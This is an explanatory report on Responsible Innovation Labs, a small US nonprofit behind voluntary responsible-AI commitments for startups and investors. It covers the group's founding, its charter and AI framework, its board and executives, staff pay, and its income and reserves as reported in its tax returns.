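# Responsible Innovation Labs: leadership, funding and governance

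## What Responsible Innovation Labs is and how it began

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) is a small American nonprofit that tries to get technology startups and their investors to think about the harm a product might do while the company is still young enough to change course. It writes guides, holds events and gathers public endorsements for voluntary commitments, the best known of which concern artificial intelligence. Hemant Taneja, the head of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, founded it with Jon Zieger and Diede van Lamoen, two former executives of the payments company Stripe. Gaurab Bansal took over as its paid head in September 2023. RIL is separate from several organisations with similar names, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Responsible Innovation, the Responsible AI Institute and the Australian National University's Responsible Innovation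 Lab.

RIL reported four employees for 2024, down from six the year before, and spent about $1.1 million. It is small, but it wrote in its 2023 tax return, whose raw data the website Siviq republishes, that it had brought together limited partners (the endowments, pension funds and other institutions that invest in venture firms' funds) with more than $500 billion under management.

### What the tax returns reveal

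RIL is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It pays no federal income tax on the donations it raises, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it has to use its money for charitable purposes, stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying. Unless it is very small, it also has to file a Form 990, a public annual return that covers its income, spending, directors and top salaries. Much of what an outsider can check about RIL comes from these returns. ProPublica's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of nonprofit filings, covers 2021 to 2024.

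A Form 990 includes the organisation's own description of its mission and work as well as its finances. But the public version does not identify donors. In the 2024 return, as Siviq reproduces it, every field for a contributor's name, address or gift contains the word "RESTRICTED". The form also does not list member firms or record what the directors discussed. The financial figures are RIL's own, and it reported in both 2023 and 2024 that no independent accountant had audited or reviewed its financial statements. The newest listed return covers the period up to December 2024.

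### The founding

Zieger told the origin story to a Stanford audience in Stanford eCorner's *What is Responsible Innovation?* (2021). He left Stripe, where he had been general counsel, at the beginning of 2020, took some time off, and then began talking with former colleagues and friends in the industry. They believed that ambitious technology companies were essential to solving problems like climate change and access to healthcare, but that the industry had also moved fast and broken things that were very hard to fix.

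His example was a conference on algorithmic news that the Associated Press hosted in 2008 or early 2009. Academics there warned about filter bubbles, in which software sorts people into separate streams of information. As he remembered it, people from Google, Facebook and elsewhere replied that most people did not get their news from the internet. Zieger thought that someone could have taken the warning half-seriously, measured the problem and tracked it. The argument for working with startups in particular is that later is too late, because a company's incentives become harder to change as it builds businesses around them and makes promises to investors.

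To explain why a startup would listen to RIL, Zieger said that companies already faced pressure from employees and from investors with social goals, but that this pressure came in one-off bursts and worked badly on private companies, which disclose little. RIL would write practical tools, turn them into standards over time, and get venture firms to apply the standards when they invested in companies and acquirers to apply them when they bought companies. Investors were part of the plan from early on because they had some leverage.

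The three founders had worked together through General Catalyst's early investment in Stripe, where van Lamoen had been head of international, according to a press release by Responsible Innovation Labs (2022). Speaking at Stanford, Zieger said General Catalyst had introduced him to founders at the companies it had invested in, which spared him a lot of cold emails.

RIL existed by September 2021, when it already had a team and a class of interns. InfluenceWatch, an online encyclopedia of advocacy groups and their funders, credits the charter members with founding it in June 2022, which is too late. RIL announced on June 13, 2022 that its advisory board had ratified its charter, but Zieger had been presenting himself as co-founder and executive director well before then. *Speaker Series Recap* (Ryan, 2022) describes him doing so in April 2022, and the Stanford talk is earlier. The talk's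 date, "01-09-2021", must mean September 1 rather than January 9, since the host describes it as part of a summer series and Zieger refers back to the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

RIL was formed in 2020 and has its legal home in Delaware, according to its tax returns for 2023 and 2024, which are the best evidence of its legal founding. The returns give only the year of formation, but Delaware's corporate register would have the exact date. The first return ProPublica lists is for 2021 because RIL reported no contributions for 2020, and nonprofits that take in less than $50,000 only have to send the tax authority an electronic postcard, which ProPublica's database leaves out. RIL began raising money in 2021 and adopted its charter in 2022.

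### The charter and its members

The charter is a statement of values. It commits signers to innovate intentionally and to operate with accountability and transparency, according to RIL's summary in its 2022 return, reproduced on the data site Intellispect. It then lists five values: shared prosperity, sustainability, respect for people, societal responsibility and inclusion. These are probably the "five pillars" that RIL mentioned but didn't name in the June 2022 announcement. Zieger's Stanford talk had four, the first of which was privacy, safety and security, which is much more concrete than "respecting people".

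Organisations became members, in a sense closer to public endorsers, by committing to the charter. Venture firms also agreed to use their networks to recruit technology companies. RIL collected no membership dues in 2022, 2023 or 2024, and in 2023 and 2024 it told the tax authority that it had no members in the legal sense, who could elect the board or approve its decisions.

The endorsers included the venture firms General Catalyst, Bessemer Venture Partners, Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital, and companies such as the writing-software maker Grammarly, the payroll company Gusto and the glasses retailer Warby Parker. Oxford University Endowment Management and Princo, which invests Princeton's endowment, were the most unusual endorsers because they are limited partners, which supply the money that venture firms invest. If they asked venture firms about responsible practices, the firms would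 have a reason to care. The Ford Foundation, one of RIL's funders, was also an endorser.

The number of members depends on who is counted. Vanham (2022), in a newsletter for Fortune, put the group at four dozen companies and investment firms in November 2022. InfluenceWatch lists 56 names from RIL's website as of August 2023. RIL's 2022 return gives "nearly 100", but that includes individual advisers and anyone who had signed up to one of its other commitments, including those on AI.

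RIL announced that its new members were forming working groups around the five pillars to write standards, which it planned to publish in the last quarter of 2022. Its newsletter from around that time lists a report on carbon accounting tools, survey results on who is accountable for technology's effects, and a memo on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but no set of standards. RIL issued its first set a year later, covering only AI.

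The Responsible Innovation Founders Summit did take place on schedule, on November 10, 2022, in San Francisco, New York and online. RIL ran it with the Startups and Society Initiative, a group of founders who made free tools for building companies responsibly. Vanham called the summit "inaugural", but Morrison Foerster's *Responsible Innovation Founder Summit*, a law firm's notice about one of the speakers, called it the second annual one. The firm may have been counting the earlier FutureProof Tech Summit, which the Startups and Society Initiative had held for a similar audience. Attendance figures also differ. InfluenceWatch cites RIL's own page for nearly 500 people, while the Startups and Society Initiative later claimed more than 700.

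### The responsible AI framework

RIL first drew wider notice in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and startups had to worry about where they kept their cash. RIL held a webinar that month on the lessons from the failure and published a guide to managing company funds in June, by which time its main project was AI.

Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* names the twenty members of the drafting group. They included Meta's chief ethicist, a policy analyst from Anthropic, a former chief technology officer of the United States, the dean of MIT's computing college, and Taneja and two others from General Catalyst. The group met weekly through the summer. They argued that existing AI guidance suited large companies with compliance staff, and that startups had not adopted it.

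RIL released the result on November 14, 2023. It consists of a short set of voluntary commitments and a longer protocol that explains how to carry them out. There are five parts, which Adams, in *A better way to build*, described for a conference session when she was on RIL's staff:

1. Set up internal governance for AI, for example through a forum of stakeholders.
2. Document how the system works, protect users' privacy and disclose what is appropriate.
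3. Forecast risks and benefits, including the system's limits, and use the forecast in designing the product.
4. Audit and test the outputs, including for bias and by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave.
5. Collect feedback and keep improving.

Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) reported that, under the draft, venture firms that signed would also consider the commitments when examining a company before investing, and encourage companies they already owned stakes in to adopt them. This was weaker than Zieger's 2021 plan to build standards into the investment process, because firms only had to "consider" and "encourage" them. Axios also pointed out that a venture firm does not usually control the companies it funds. The San Francisco Chronicle's report on the launch, republished as GovTech's *Tech leaders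 release AI safety principles with federal backing*, noted that there was no clear way to enforce the pledge.

The US Commerce Department played a smaller part in this than some headlines implied. Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use*, reported that the government would enter into a voluntary agreement with venture firms. Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) called it a partnership. However, a senior Commerce official confirmed to Axios in September only that the department had given RIL feedback about its priorities. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then appeared at the San Francisco launch and praised the protocol in a statement. This did not make the protocol a government standard, and nothing in the coverage suggests that Commerce took on any duties under it.

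Thirty-five investors had signed by launch day, among them Lux Capital, Mayfield and Bain Capital. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not." RIL later put the total at more than 100 organisations, over 50 of them venture firms. Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*, a law firm's note to clients, also gives a total of more than 100. The law firm expected signatories to start asking startups for risk forecasts and detailed testing plans, but the number of signatures doesn't show whether they did. RIL acknowledged in its 2023 return that it needed better measures of its impact than attendance and the number of signatories.

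### From coalition to infrastructure

In the same return, RIL wrote that it was still refining its "purpose, priorities, and business model". It had postponed its 2023 summit to the following year, partly to save money for it. Bansal had begun a strategy review soon after he arrived. RIL eventually wanted recurring revenue from industry, but thought it first had to decide what to offer.

The mission statements changed over the same period. The 2022 return describes RIL as "a coalition of leading investors and technology executives" who see the need for a more rigorous approach. The 2023 return describes it as "a community of leading founders and investors" that aims to stimulate demand for responsible innovation and supply the tools to meet it, though the summary at the front still uses the coalition wording. By 2024 the statement no longer mentions investors or uses the word "responsible",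 and describes RIL as building "infrastructure that helps high-performing startups drive competitive advantage" in ways that also help people to flourish and avoid harming them or the planet.

RIL used to open with who its supporters were and what the industry owed society, and it now opens with what a founder stands to gain. But the change is easy to overstate. RIL had already used the word "infrastructure" further down in its 2022 return, and had argued there that responsible innovation creates value for companies. It also kept the coalition in its 2024 return as one of two programmes, under the name "consortium". The other programme, "labs", offers research and training to entrepreneurs.

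RIL's output since then fits the new pitch. It stopped its weekly AI newsletter after the March 14, 2024 issue and published a guide to election risks for startups that April. In June 2025 it published the essay "Growth, for Good". On July 15, 2025 it held an invitation-only symposium in San Francisco about AI and jobs. The announced speakers included Taneja and the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan. RIL told founders in its invitation, *AI Builders* (2025), that companies that planned for the effects on workers would grow more smoothly and run less risk of overly broad regulation. The symposium was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

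Around this time RIL also absorbed the Startups and Society Initiative. The Initiative's undated notice includes an invitation to RIL's EDGES summit in September 2025, so the two had joined by then, probably earlier that year. It reads more like a handover than a merger of equals, because the Initiative's founders wrote that RIL would look after the shared mission while they turned to other parts of the field.

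As of December 2025, the latest post in the newsletter archive of Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) was a Labor Day essay from August 29. It is unclear whether RIL has published or run anything in 2026.

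## The board, the advisers and the investors behind them

The three people with legal authority over RIL are its founders. They hold the governing roles in every tax return that ProPublica lists, from 2021 to 2024. Since 2022, Jon Zieger has been president and secretary, and Diede van Lamoen has been treasurer. Hemant Taneja is a director but not an officer.

### The board of directors

All three board members have other work involving startups. Taneja is chief executive of General Catalyst, which had $25 billion in assets when Kate Clark profiled him for The Information. Zieger advises dozens of startups and is an angel investor, someone who invests their own money in very young companies, according to San Francisco State University's *2025 Responsible Innovation & Entrepreneurship Conference Speakers' Bios*. Van Lamoen is managing partner of GoGlobal Ventures, which invests in and advises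 early-stage technology companies, according to an undated biography, *Diede van Lamoen*. The board members know the business RIL wants to improve, but none of them comes from outside it.

A board like this can hire and dismiss the executive director, set his pay, approve the budget and amend the bylaws. It also chooses its own members, since RIL has no legal members to elect them. Under Delaware's default rules, a meeting needs two of the three directors and a decision needs two votes, although RIL's bylaws could require more. Under those rules, Taneja needs only one of his co-founders to agree with him to pass a decision. Gaurab Bansal, who runs RIL day to day, appears to have no vote, because RIL counted only three voting directors.

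The directors leave most of the work to Bansal. In its 2024 return, reproduced by Siviq, RIL reported that each director worked an average of one hour a week, while Bansal worked 40.

### Conflicts of interest, pay and the missing audit

RIL classed all three directors as independent in 2024. The term has a narrower meaning on a Form 990 than in ordinary speech. Roughly, a director is independent if the charity doesn't pay them a salary or more than $10,000 as a contractor, and if neither they nor their close relatives have business dealings with it that it must report. A director can invest in the kind of company the charity advises, or run a firm that has signed its pledges, and still count as independent.

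RIL also answered "no" when the form asked whether any of its directors or officers had a family or business relationship with another. That may well be correct, although Zonebourse's *Diede van Lamoen*, a profile on a French financial site, names van Lamoen and Taneja as the 2017 founders of Commure, which makes software for doctors. Having founded a company together isn't enough to count as a business relationship. The main test is whether both people are currently directors, officers or owners of more than 10% of the same business, or do substantial business with each other. Zonebourse gives no end date for van Lamoen's posts at Commure, so it is unclear whether van Lamoen still holds them.

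The charity has written policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing and document retention. It reported that directors and officers disclose possible conflicts every year and that it monitors compliance. It explains the process in one sentence: "The board is asked to disclose any conflicts of interest." That leaves out who judges a disclosure and whether the director concerned stays out of the vote. If one of the three directors stepped aside, two long-standing colleagues would be left to decide.

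The board reviews and approves the executive director's pay each year. RIL told the tax authority that the process included independent approval, comparison with pay elsewhere and a written record. It ticked only board approval when asked separately which methods it had used, leaving a salary survey, an outside consultant and other charities' returns unticked.

Bansal keeps RIL's books and signed its 2024 return. The accounts have no outside audit or review, so the main check on Bansal is the board, whose members received a copy of the return before RIL filed it.

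Charity Navigator, a website that rates American charities, marks RIL down for having no audit oversight committee. This is mostly a consequence of the missing audit, because a charity only has to answer the question about such a committee if an accountant has examined its accounts. RIL left that question blank, but reported that no committee could act on the board's behalf.

Charity Navigator also gives RIL zero for financial statements. RIL offers its statements to anyone who asks, so the mark probably refers to audited ones. The third zero is for not putting the tax form on its website, which matches the return, where RIL ticked only "upon request". The favourable marks also match the return, in which RIL reported no loans to or from officers, no significant diversion of assets, and a policy on keeping records.

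### The advisory board

The famous names were on a different board. Responsible Innovation Labs listed fifteen advisers when it announced its charter in June 2022:

| Main position in June 2022 | Advisers |
|---|---|
| General Catalyst | Hemant Taneja; Ken Chenault, former head of American Express; Ken Frazier, executive chairman and former head of Merck |
| Other investment firms | Jim Breyer (Breyer Capital); Lila Preston (Generation Investment Management) |
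| Founders and heads of companies | Toyin Ajayi (Cityblock); Neil Blumenthal (Warby Parker); Rachel Carlson (Guild Education); Rick Klausner (Altos Labs); Josh Reeves (Gusto); Glen Tullman (Transcarent) |
| Former chief executive | Sam Palmisano (IBM) |
| Universities | Jon Iwata (Yale); Youngme Moon (Harvard) |
| Nonprofit | Maurice Jones (OneTen) |

Taneja chaired it. Chenault was General Catalyst's chairman and Frazier led its health initiatives, so three of the fifteen members came from the firm. Eleven of the fifteen were investors or company heads. Moon, an academic, was also a director of Warby Parker, Mastercard, Unilever and the restaurant chain Sweetgreen.

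The advisers were actively involved, at least at the start. They ratified the charter, and Zieger said he had worked with them on strategy. They were also the core of the coalition that endorsed the charter. Eleven of the fifteen belonged to organisations that appear in InfluenceWatch's list of endorsers from August 2023, including Cityblock, Guild, Transcarent and OneTen, so most of them were approving a promise their own organisations would make.

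It is unclear whether the advisory board still exists. RIL called Taneja "Director & Advisory Board Chair" in its returns for 2022 and 2023, but only "Director" in its return for 2024. It also reported three volunteers for 2024. Charities are supposed to include unpaid directors in that number, and RIL had exactly three. If a dozen advisers had still been giving their time, RIL would have had reason to count them too, but the figure can be an estimate, and a board can exist on paper without meeting. RIL has announced neither new advisers nor the end of the board in its newsletter.

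Taneja's title is also confusing. RIL called him "the Labs' Chairman" in 2022, and a copy of his LinkedIn profile on Icebreaker, from 2024 or later, still lists him as chairman. None of the four returns lists him as chair of the board of directors. The title may have come from the advisory board, which had no legal power. His power comes from his seat as a director.

### Plans to enlarge the board

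RIL described "board expansion and strengthening our fiduciary mechanisms" as opportunities in its 2023 return, according to the text reproduced by the nonprofit-data site Cause IQ. Fiduciary mechanisms are the arrangements that make directors put the charity's interests ahead of their own. RIL did not say how many seats it might add, who would fill them or when.

A year later RIL had added no directors. It also reported no significant change to its governing documents in 2024, so if it strengthened anything, it did so without substantially rewriting its bylaws. Absorbing the Startups and Society Initiative in 2025 would have been a natural time to add directors, but the Initiative's notice about joining didn't mention a board seat.

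A director who joined in 2025 or 2026 wouldn't appear in any return published so far. With the usual extension, RIL's return for 2025 was due in November 2026, and public databases often take months to add new returns. The 2025 return should show whether the board grew.

### General Catalyst's ties to RIL

Taneja's directorship is the strongest link between RIL and General Catalyst, and his family's foundation has also given RIL money. Transcarent, the health company run by RIL adviser Glen Tullman, marked its copy of RIL's June 2022 announcement "Released by General Catalyst", which suggests that General Catalyst helped with publicity.

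Taneja had a financial interest in some of the companies that endorsed the charter. STVP's *Build, Don't Break*, a page for a talk he gave at Stanford, names him as an early investor in three of them, Grammarly, Gusto and Samsara. Grammarly's chief executive was also in the group that drafted the AI framework, though most of the members Responsible Innovation Labs lists had no post at General Catalyst.

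General Catalyst has used its connection to RIL in Washington. Carlson (2023), in *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*, told a Senate forum on AI and national security that the firm had taken "a leading role in the policy discussion among technology investors", citing its signature on RIL's commitments and Taneja's chairmanship of RIL. She also said that General Catalyst was one of the largest investors in new AI technology, and asked for uniform "pro-innovation" rules across allied countries and public spending to make computing power cheaper. A firm with such large AI investments benefits when its chief executive also chairs a nonprofit for responsible innovation.

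This is good evidence that General Catalyst benefits from RIL, but much weaker evidence that it controls RIL. RIL's statement that no outsider could appoint directors or veto decisions also applies to General Catalyst. RIL also reported no business transactions in 2024 with its directors or companies they controlled, and said that no outside organisation had paid anyone listed in its return for their work at RIL. As far as the record shows, Taneja's influence comes from his one vote out of three and whatever weight his colleagues give his opinion.

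### Whose interests RIL serves

When the AI framework came out in November 2023, the loudest critics were other investors and technology enthusiasts, who thought RIL would hold startups back. It would be reasonable to object that a charity with this board will speak for large investors, but that wasn't the main complaint.

Marc Andreessen's "Absolutely not" was the best-known reaction. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, a report on the launch in the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, collected others from X, including a joke that founders now had a list of venture firms not to raise money from and a jibe that the signers wanted to get into the good graces of "old geezers". It also included a defence by the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who said Taneja and the firms were respected and did good work. The newsletter's writer objected to the vague definitions, the approach to testing and auditing, and a lack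 of optimism about technology. Clark described a "loud chorus of jeers" from other venture capitalists about Taneja's wider belief that profit should come with purpose.

Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) came closer to the objection about investors' interests. Its reporter called RIL a self-regulation effort "established by venture firms like General Catalyst". This is imprecise, since three individuals founded RIL, but it shows how closely outsiders associated it with the firm. The article also pointed out that venture capitalists on both sides of the argument had similar incentives, and that airing their values was a way to market themselves to founders. That applies as much to General Catalyst as to Andreessen Horowitz, which had announced plans that same week to donate to members of Congress who shared its pro-technology aims.

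Taneja replied that trust had to come first. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, he told an audience that the task was less about regulating technology than about governance, self-regulation and "radical collaboration" with Washington. When he announced the commitments, he argued that investors had to hold themselves accountable for what they funded. He also warned that the government's new reporting requirements for AI could turn into regulation that slowed innovation, but thought that antagonising officials was the wrong way to prevent this.

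Bansal defended the framework on more commercial grounds, telling Confino that it promoted growth for young companies as well as responsible innovation. He and Lauren Wagner, an adviser to RIL, argued that investors and customers would avoid a startup that couldn't assure them it used AI responsibly. Someone close to the project told Confino that another reason for concentrating on startups was to keep AI regulations from favouring the biggest technology companies.

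These are decent answers to the charge that RIL would hurt startups. They do little to answer the charge that it serves investors, and the last one arguably supports it, because rules that are lighter for startups also benefit the firms that own shares in them. But RIL's pledge didn't replace a binding rule that already covered these companies. The mandatory evaluations under President Biden's executive order would apply only to developers of the most powerful models, as InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* reported, while RIL's guidelines were meant for potentially thousands of startups.

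Taneja has a possible conflict of interest, even if he has never acted on it, because he helps govern a charity whose advice affects companies his firm invests in. Neither the returns nor the press coverage contains evidence of influence, such as a draft that General Catalyst had softened or guidance that favoured its companies over their rivals. The finished commitments required little of investors, which suited the other venture firms that signed as much as it suited General Catalyst.

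## The executives, from Jon Zieger to Gaurab Bansal

RIL's directors each work about an hour a week, so most of what the organization does depends on its executive director. Three people have held the job: Jon Zieger from the start, Jama Adams as interim head in 2023, and Gaurab Bansal from September 2023. Only Bansal's start date is firm. The best evidence for the other dates is the titles people used in public and the ones RIL listed in its tax returns.

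### Jon Zieger

Zieger, a lawyer, worked at the firm Perkins Coie, according to InfluenceWatch, and spent almost a decade at Microsoft, where he oversaw legal work for search, advertising and other online products. He became Stripe's general counsel in January 2012, when the company was less than two years old, according to *Jon M Zieger of Stripe*, a profile by Chambers, a firm that ranks lawyers.

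In his Stanford eCorner talk, Zieger described how Stripe had dealt with regulators. Before the company needed a licence to move other people's money, which it knew it eventually would, it booked a hospitality suite at the regulators' annual conference and invited officials in to learn what it did and how to contact it. Zieger contrasted this with Uber, which at the time was setting up in cities first and dealing with regulators later. He thought Stripe's approach had worked better for the business and for society. RIL did something similar when it sought the Commerce Department's views on its AI framework.

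RIL was the first nonprofit Zieger had built. He borrowed his method from Patrick Collison, a Stripe co-founder, who used to take a hard problem to the best people he could find and distil what they told him. Zieger's team had about 100 conversations with founders, interviewed outside experts and planned to test its drafts with companies.

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) planned to start with a framework for platform governance, meaning decisions about who may use a product and when to shut someone out. The framework doesn't appear in RIL's *Resources*, a list of the guides in its newsletter that goes back to March 2022, though RIL may have published it elsewhere. The early entries are mostly responses to the news. RIL wrote an open letter to technology chief executives less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and a memo for companies on reproductive healthcare five days after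 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

Zieger was still calling himself executive director in April 2022. RIL's return for that year lists him as president and secretary, and lists nobody as executive director. But a charity has to list anyone who served as its top manager during the year, whatever they earned, and the only other people on the 2022 list are the treasurer, a director and a product manager. So Zieger probably ran RIL for all or nearly all of 2022. His pay fell from $21,208 in 2022 to $4,500 in 2023, which would fit a handover early in 2023. By August 2023 RIL's website listed him as "Founding Executive Director", though that could just mean he was the first.

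### Jama Adams

*Jama Adams*, a profile on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts, lists chief operating officer and interim executive director of RIL among Adams's past roles, without dates. Adams was almost certainly interim executive director in 2023, before Bansal arrived, because the 2022 return doesn't mention Adams. The 2023 return lists Adams as chief operating officer, presumably because Adams held that job once Bansal had taken over.

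Adams had studied political science at UCLA and public policy at Harvard, and had worked on investor strategy at Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to build fusion power plants. RIL did much of the work on the AI framework, its best-known product, during the short interim period before it hired a permanent replacement for Zieger. It is unclear how much of that work Adams led.

Adams stayed on for a while after the framework came out in November. Adams's undated conference proposal describes the launch as past and proposes Bansal and Philip Chow, the chief executive of Humanitas, as speakers. Humanitas is a startup that makes AI tools for charities, and Adams wrote that it had put some of the framework's resources into practice. The list of signatories doesn't show whether any startup has used the framework.

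Adams isn't on the pay list for 2024. This doesn't prove that Adams had left, because a charity can omit an employee who is neither an officer nor paid more than $100,000. But at the 2023 rate of pay, Adams would have passed $100,000 in about six months. Adams most likely left, or at least began working far fewer hours, between November 2023 and the middle of 2024.

### Gaurab Bansal before RIL

Bansal started out as a public school teacher, then became a lawyer for technology companies and other startups. He worked as a lawyer on Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign before joining the administration. This is his own account, from a profile NBC News ran late in Obama's presidency. The source used here is NBC News Clone's *Gaurab Bansal*, a copy on a site that adapts NBC's articles, which makes it weaker evidence than the original.

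By the time of the profile he was Deputy Assistant to the President, a rank one step below the most senior White House staff, and Deputy Cabinet Secretary. The deputy cabinet secretary helps to run the office that passes information between the president and the departments and agencies, and that helps to coordinate their policies and public statements. The cabinet secretary heads this office but, despite the title, doesn't run a department or sit in the cabinet.

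That experience was useful to Bansal, who was about to launch a set of AI commitments with the Commerce Secretary on stage. He told Axios (2023) that RIL had spoken with Biden administration officials several times before the release and was spending more time on Capitol Hill.

It is unclear what he did between January 2017, when the Obama administration ended, and September 2023. In its 2023 return, RIL explained the appointment by citing his "cross-sector experience" but did not name an employer.

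### The strategy sprint

RIL wrote in that return that Bansal had "a running start", but he had only about two months before the AI launch and the annual summit, which RIL had planned for the same week in mid-November, and he also had to work out what the organisation was for.

The launch went ahead, but RIL postponed the summit, partly to save money. It also wanted to evaluate its existing and proposed programmes first, according to the text reproduced in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Responsible Innovation Labs*. It is unclear whether a summit took place in 2024. The next one with a known date is EDGES, in September 2025.

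RIL called the review a "strategy sprint". It wanted a plan it could afford and programmes that fitted its mission. It already had some things to build on, such as the group of venture investors that had kept meeting after the AI launch. RIL thought this group was valuable because investors from rival firms rarely learn together. It had also updated its website and presentations.

By the end of 2024 RIL had its two programmes, the consortium and the labs, but it reported no income from services that year, according to ProPublica. So whatever the sprint recommended, donors were still paying for everything more than a year after Bansal arrived. RIL had said it wanted recurring revenue from industry, though a charity can live on donations, so the lack of service income isn't necessarily a failure.

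### What Bansal thinks startups need

Bansal told Axios that existing guidance doesn't suit small companies, a view the framework's drafters share. Lauren Wagner told Confino this is because big companies have whole teams for this work, including people with doctorates in the subject, and startups don't.

He also thinks that responsibility is good for business, partly because customers want AI they can trust. In the Axios interview he argued, without giving figures, that building in safeguards from the start is more efficient. He hoped that founders and investors would take the lead whether or not regulators acted soon.

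A year later he was writing more about Washington. He gave his views most fully in *AI’s future depends on who’s at the table*, an opinion piece for the government technology site FedScoop, published before the November 2024 election. He argued that it mattered less who won than who got to write the rules, and that only the largest technology companies were part of that discussion. Those companies can afford new regulation and can wait while lawyers work out what an ambiguous rule means, but a startup can't do either. Rules written with only large companies involved could protect them from smaller competitors, even if nobody intended that.

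He gave several figures in support:

- The five technology companies with the largest lobbying operations spent a combined $76 million on lobbying in 2022, by RIL's own analysis of data from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics.
- AI lobbying grew by 185% from 2022 to 2023.
- More than 80% of the corporate voices at the Senate's AI Insight Forums came from the largest technology companies and other big enterprises.
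- The Department of Homeland Security's AI safety board had 22 members and, by his count, no startup among them.

The general point is plausible, but the last two figures support it less well than they appear to. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both sat on the Homeland Security board, and Confino had described those two companies as startups a year earlier, though Bansal evidently had much smaller firms in mind. Teresa Carlson of General Catalyst, which invests in startups, spoke at the Senate forum on national security. Bansal's description of the biggest companies as "the only voice in the room" therefore goes too far, although a founder with ten employees may not feel represented by a large venture firm.

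In the article, Bansal defended "permissionless innovation", the freedom to launch a product without asking anyone first, but argued that careless behaviour by technology companies puts that freedom at risk. He wrote that founders he speaks to want clarity and a level playing field. He wanted policymakers to encourage responsible practice through standards, transparency and market mechanisms as well as rules, and compared this change to the movement that made quality a normal part of manufacturing. He also asked founders to spend time with policymakers, and pointed out that many founders work far from Silicon Valley, in places like Pittsburgh and Salt Lake City, where they might interest a wider range of legislators.

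He rejected the idea that every guardrail is a threat, but he didn't name a bill he supported or a rule he wanted to change. It is hard to tell from the article which guardrails he would accept for a startup, or how far his position differs from that of investors who simply want less regulation.

Bansal gave a somewhat different diagnosis on a podcast around the same election. He described a "practice gap" in responsible innovation between what companies endorse and what they do. According to the hosts' summary of the episode, Literal Humans' *US Election Special with Gaurab Bansal, Executive Director of Responsible Innovation Labs*, he attributed the gap largely to the complicated regulations American startups face and to constant political change. The conversation also covered misinformation and the influence on policymakers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to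 do the most good and has put a lot of effort into AI risks.

This is hard to reconcile with RIL's earlier explanation. Adams had written in the conference proposal that regulators had focused mostly on the largest companies and the most powerful models, and had paid relatively little attention to startups. If so, AI regulation can't be the main reason startups neglect responsible AI. Bansal may have meant all the state and federal rules a young company faces, not just those on AI, and the summary may have oversimplified what he said. Still, the 2023 explanation that startups lack the people and practical guidance is more convincing, and it identifies the problem that RIL can do something about.

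### Pay and staff

The table gives the pay RIL reported for each person named in its returns, as ProPublica lists it. The amount after a plus sign is other compensation, which usually means benefits such as health insurance.

| Person | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaurab Bansal | not listed | not listed | $79,833 + $3,798 | $260,000 + $8,941 |
| Jama Adams | not listed | not listed | $205,910 | not listed |
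| Luisa Reyes | not listed | $120,000 + $5,470 | $120,000 + $6,567 | $122,275 + $5,858 |
| Jon Zieger | $10,358 | $21,208 + $40,441 | $4,500 | $0 |
| Diede van Lamoen | $3,750 | $7,000 + $24,966 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Hemant Taneja | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Bansal's reported pay roughly tripled in 2024 because the 2023 figure, $79,833, covers only the months after he joined. Someone on $260,000 a year would earn that in a little under four months, so his salary was probably the same from the beginning.

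The bigger change came when Zieger stepped back. RIL had paid him very little as executive director, presumably because, as a former general counsel of Stripe, he didn't need the money. To recruit a successor from outside, it had to pay a normal executive salary. Zieger's $40,441 in other compensation for 2022 is odd next to his pay of $21,208, but family health insurance can cost as much for a part-time officer as for a full-time one.

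Reyes is the only employee whom RIL listed in all three of its returns from 2022 to 2024, a period in which it changed executive directors twice. RIL listed Reyes first as product manager, then as community product manager, then as program manager.

RIL reported six employees for 2023 and four for 2024, counting everyone on the payroll at any point in the year. Paid officers usually count as employees too, so Zieger and van Lamoen may be two of the six. Neither was paid in 2024, which could explain the whole drop. In that case, RIL had about four other employees in both years.

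Other evidence points to a very small team. RIL's 2024 salaries, excluding those of Bansal and Reyes, came to about $151,000 for the other two employees, one of whom may have been Adams for part of the year. Civic Intelligence's *Responsible Innovation Labs*, a page of pension data, lists three participants in RIL's workplace retirement plan. The plan held barely more than that year's contributions, so RIL had probably just set it up.

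A staff of three or four can run events and edit guides, but it needs outsiders for most of the expertise. The group that drafted the AI framework was several times the size of RIL's staff. So small a staff would also have struggled to check whether more than 100 signatories were keeping their promises, even if RIL had wanted to.

### Since 2024

The last firm evidence that Bansal was in charge is his signature on the 2024 return, which RIL can't have filed before 2025. It is unclear whether he still runs RIL in December 2026. There is no sign that his title has changed to chief executive, and SC Media's *Gaurab Bansal*, an undated contributor page on a cybersecurity news site, also calls him executive director. RIL must list anyone who ran it during 2025 in its next return, so any change of leadership that year should appear there, even if RIL never announced it.

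## Who pays for it and where the money goes

Foundations pay for most of what RIL does. It raised $4.4 million between 2021 and 2024, almost all of it in donations, and more than half of that came in 2024. By the end of that year it had spent $2.9 million.

### Income, spending and reserves

The dollar figures below come from RIL's tax returns, as ProPublica lists them. The last column shows net assets (what RIL owns minus what it owes) divided by its average monthly spending that year.

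| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Months of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $614,060 | $289,216 | $324,844 | 13.5 |
| 2022 | $353,253 | $620,151 | $57,946 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | $981,435 | $832,493 | $206,888 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | $2,490,600 | $1,136,191 | $1,561,297 | 16.5 |

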